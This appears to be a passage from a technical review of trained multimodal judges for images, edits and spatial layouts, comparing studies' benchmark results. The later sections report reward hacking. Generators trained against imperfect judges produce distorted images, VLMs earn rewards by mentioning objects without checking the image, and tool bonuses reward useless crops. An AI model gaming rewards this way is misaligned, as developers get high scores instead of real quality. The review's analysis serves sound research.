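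The trained judges were still behind GPT-4o at scoring. Their plain average correlations over the benchmark's 14 datasets were 0.35 for the Flex version and 0.38 for the Qwen version, against 0.439 for GPT-4o. Park and colleagues describe the trained judges as comparable to GPT-4o, but they compare GPT-4o's plain average with figures for the trained judges that are not plain averages.

Most of the gain in scoring didn't depend on the planted visual errors either. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples, ordinary preference pairs raised Flex-Judge's correlation from 0.404 to 0.454, pairs with planted visual errors raised it to 0.458, and ranking all three answers together raised it to 0.476. The ranking reward did matter for ranking, where ordinary pairs had almost no effect. Park and colleagues don't report this comparison for isolated visual errors, where training on planted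 errors should help most.

### Drawing boxes and zooming in

Another approach trains the judge to find the relevant part of the image before grading it. *SpatialReward*, by Long, Yang and colleagues, grades edited photographs, and is a different system from the detector-based method of the same name for generated images. If the instruction is to change a dress to silk, the judge first draws a box around the dress, then refers to that box as it compares the original with the edit. It beat EditScore, a similar judge that draws no boxes, by 11.3% on one benchmark of human preferences and 9.1% on another. SpatialReward was trained on 260,000 examples and EditScore on different data, so the boxes may not explain the whole difference.

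In *SpatialFlow-GRPO*, an overlapping team (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) ran a cleaner comparison by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 14,276 edits, once with only overall annotations and once with annotations for each edited region as well. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | EditReward-Bench, overall | Following the instruction | Leaving the rest unchanged | Multimodal RewardBench 2, one image | Several images |
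|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.2 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| Trained without regions | 69.9 | 62.7 | 51.4 | 59.1 | 54.5 |
| Trained with regions | 76.0 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 55.1 |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement, and the regions added 6 points overall. They helped the judge most in noticing unwanted changes, which makes sense because such changes can be anywhere in the picture. They made almost no difference when an edit involved several images.

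These figures aren't directly comparable with MJ1's. GPT-5 agreed with people on 73.8% of the editing pairs in MJ1's table but 61.9% here, probably because Yang and colleagues had judges score each image separately.

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to crop and enlarge parts of an image, fetch pages from long documents, and check written answers for things like length. Before training, giving the model these tools lowered its accuracy from 46.1% to 44.3% on the researchers' own benchmark for judges and from 75.4% to 50.3% on V*, a test of finding small details. After training, the tools raised accuracy from 59.2% to 64.6% on the judge benchmark and from 82.2% to 86.4% on V*.

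Even so, looking more closely at the image explains only part of ARM-Thinker's success. Its accuracy on the judging benchmark rose by 13 points without the tools, and by another 5 with them. It also improved by 12.5 points on a benchmark with no images, so it must have learned a good deal about judging in general.

The reward for using tools has a weakness too. ARM-Thinker gets a bonus if its verdict is correct and at least one tool call ran successfully. *FaithEyes* (2026) warns that such bonuses reward a crop even when it contributed nothing to the answer. A judge could enlarge an empty corner of the room, guess correctly, and still get the bonus. *VR-Thinker* extends gathering visual evidence during reasoning to video, where a judge can't take in every frame at once.

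### Training on spatial errors

Training a judge on general preferences may not help it spot spatial errors. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 365 pairs of generated images. In each pair, one image matched the prompt and the other got one to three spatial relations wrong, such as by putting a kettle on the wrong burner. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the matching image 60.2% of the time. UnifiedReward, a judge built on the same family of models and trained on general preferences, did so 60.5% of the time. Yet Ding and colleagues reported that a version of UnifiedReward beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 16 points on VL-RewardBench, a general test for judges.

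Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 image pairs with planted spatial errors. The resulting judge, SpatialScore, chose the correct image 95.8% of the time, ahead of GPT-5 (89.0%) and about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro (95.1%). Both images in a pair come with the same prompt, so the judge can't succeed by preferring better writing.

This is strong evidence that a small model can learn to check spatial relations, but the test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs, with the same three image generators. Most of the errors were also of a few kinds, such as swapping left and right. SpatialScore might do much worse on a photograph, or on a constraint such as "the lamp is closer to the bed than to the door".

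### Other kinds of image

MJ1 offers some evidence that training carries over to other kinds of tasks. Its listed training data cover generated images, editing and reasoning, but not conversations that mix text and images, and it still gained 16 points on those conversations. That was its smallest gain, and it still scored below GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on them.

The same training data can improve one model's judgments of an unfamiliar kind of image and worsen another's. Park and colleagues' training sets contain photographs, diagrams, receipts and maps, while one of their 14 test datasets consists of AI-generated pictures. On pairs from that dataset, with ties allowed, training raised the Qwen version's agreement with people from 74.3% to 77.7% but lowered the Flex version's from 61.1% to 56.7%.

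None of these studies compares its trained judge with people on furnished 3D rooms. A judge trained to choose between two pictures has had little training in deciding whether a single room meets every constraint in its description. The results suggest that a judge for rooms would need training examples of rooms with planted errors, and would still need views that show hidden objects.

### Training a generator against the judge

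A judge that agrees with people on existing pictures may stop agreeing with them once an image generator is trained on its scores. The generator produces many images, learns which ones the judge scores highly, and makes more like them, including any that score highly only because the judge is mistaken. Exploiting the judge's mistakes in this way is called reward hacking.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several rewards, including a fine-tuned multimodal judge of whether an image matches its prompt. The generator's score from that judge rose steadily, while measures of visual quality and human preference fell. With every reward, they found distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and people with extra limbs.

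The judge was unlikely to prevent this because it usually gave clean and distorted images the same score. On 202 pairs of a clean and a distorted image, it scored the clean image higher in 39, the distorted image higher in 14, and both the same in 149. Hong and colleagues then had Qwen2.5-VL-7B look specifically for distortions, using a prompt they had optimised on about 200 examples, and it preferred the clean image in 161 pairs. Training with the original judge alone had raised the generator's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.355 to 0.475, so an imperfect judge can improve some things while making others worse. Adding the distortion check during training raised the score to 0.560.

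Checking visual evidence badly can be worse than not checking it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to answer or refuse questions about images. When the reward also counted keywords for visual evidence, the share of responses that exploited the reward rose at all four model sizes (from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest). The models could earn the extra reward by mentioning objects without looking for them in the image. On questions about charts, using a VLM judge to check the evidence lowered the share from 10.0% to 8.5%.

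Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check explains the difference in results. That is plausible, but the task changed too. They also measured reward hacking with the same VLM that checked the evidence during training on charts, so the trained models may simply have learned what that VLM accepts.

SpatialScore worked better as a training signal. Tang and colleagues used it to train FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, whose SpatialScore rose from 2.18 to 7.81. The generator also improved on benchmarks with other graders. On long prompts about 3D layout, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score rose from 74.2% to 80.1%. Training the generator with a reward based on an object detector instead lowered that score from 74.2% to 40.5%, although it helped with some short prompts.

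But training against SpatialScore also seems to have inflated the score. The trained FLUX.1-dev scored 7.81 on SpatialScore, well ahead of Qwen-Image, another generator, which scored 6.74 without that training. Qwen-Image was ahead on seven of the 11 other measures that Tang and colleagues report for both. A developer who compared the two using only SpatialScore would probably have picked the wrong one.

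Judges that localise can also give a generator more precise feedback. Training the image editor OmniGen2 with *SpatialReward* raised its score on an editing benchmark by 0.90, twice the gain from using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yang and colleagues kept the same judge and changed only how the editor used the grades. Training OmniGen2 with one grade for the whole image raised its score on the same benchmark from 6.42 to 6.99. Applying each region's grade only to that part of the image raised it to 7.29. If an editor recolours a dress correctly but ruins the background, a single grade doesn't indicate which change lowered the reward. A second editor, FLUX.2-klein-4B, benefited less, scoring 6.73 with whole-image grades and 6.80 with regional ones.
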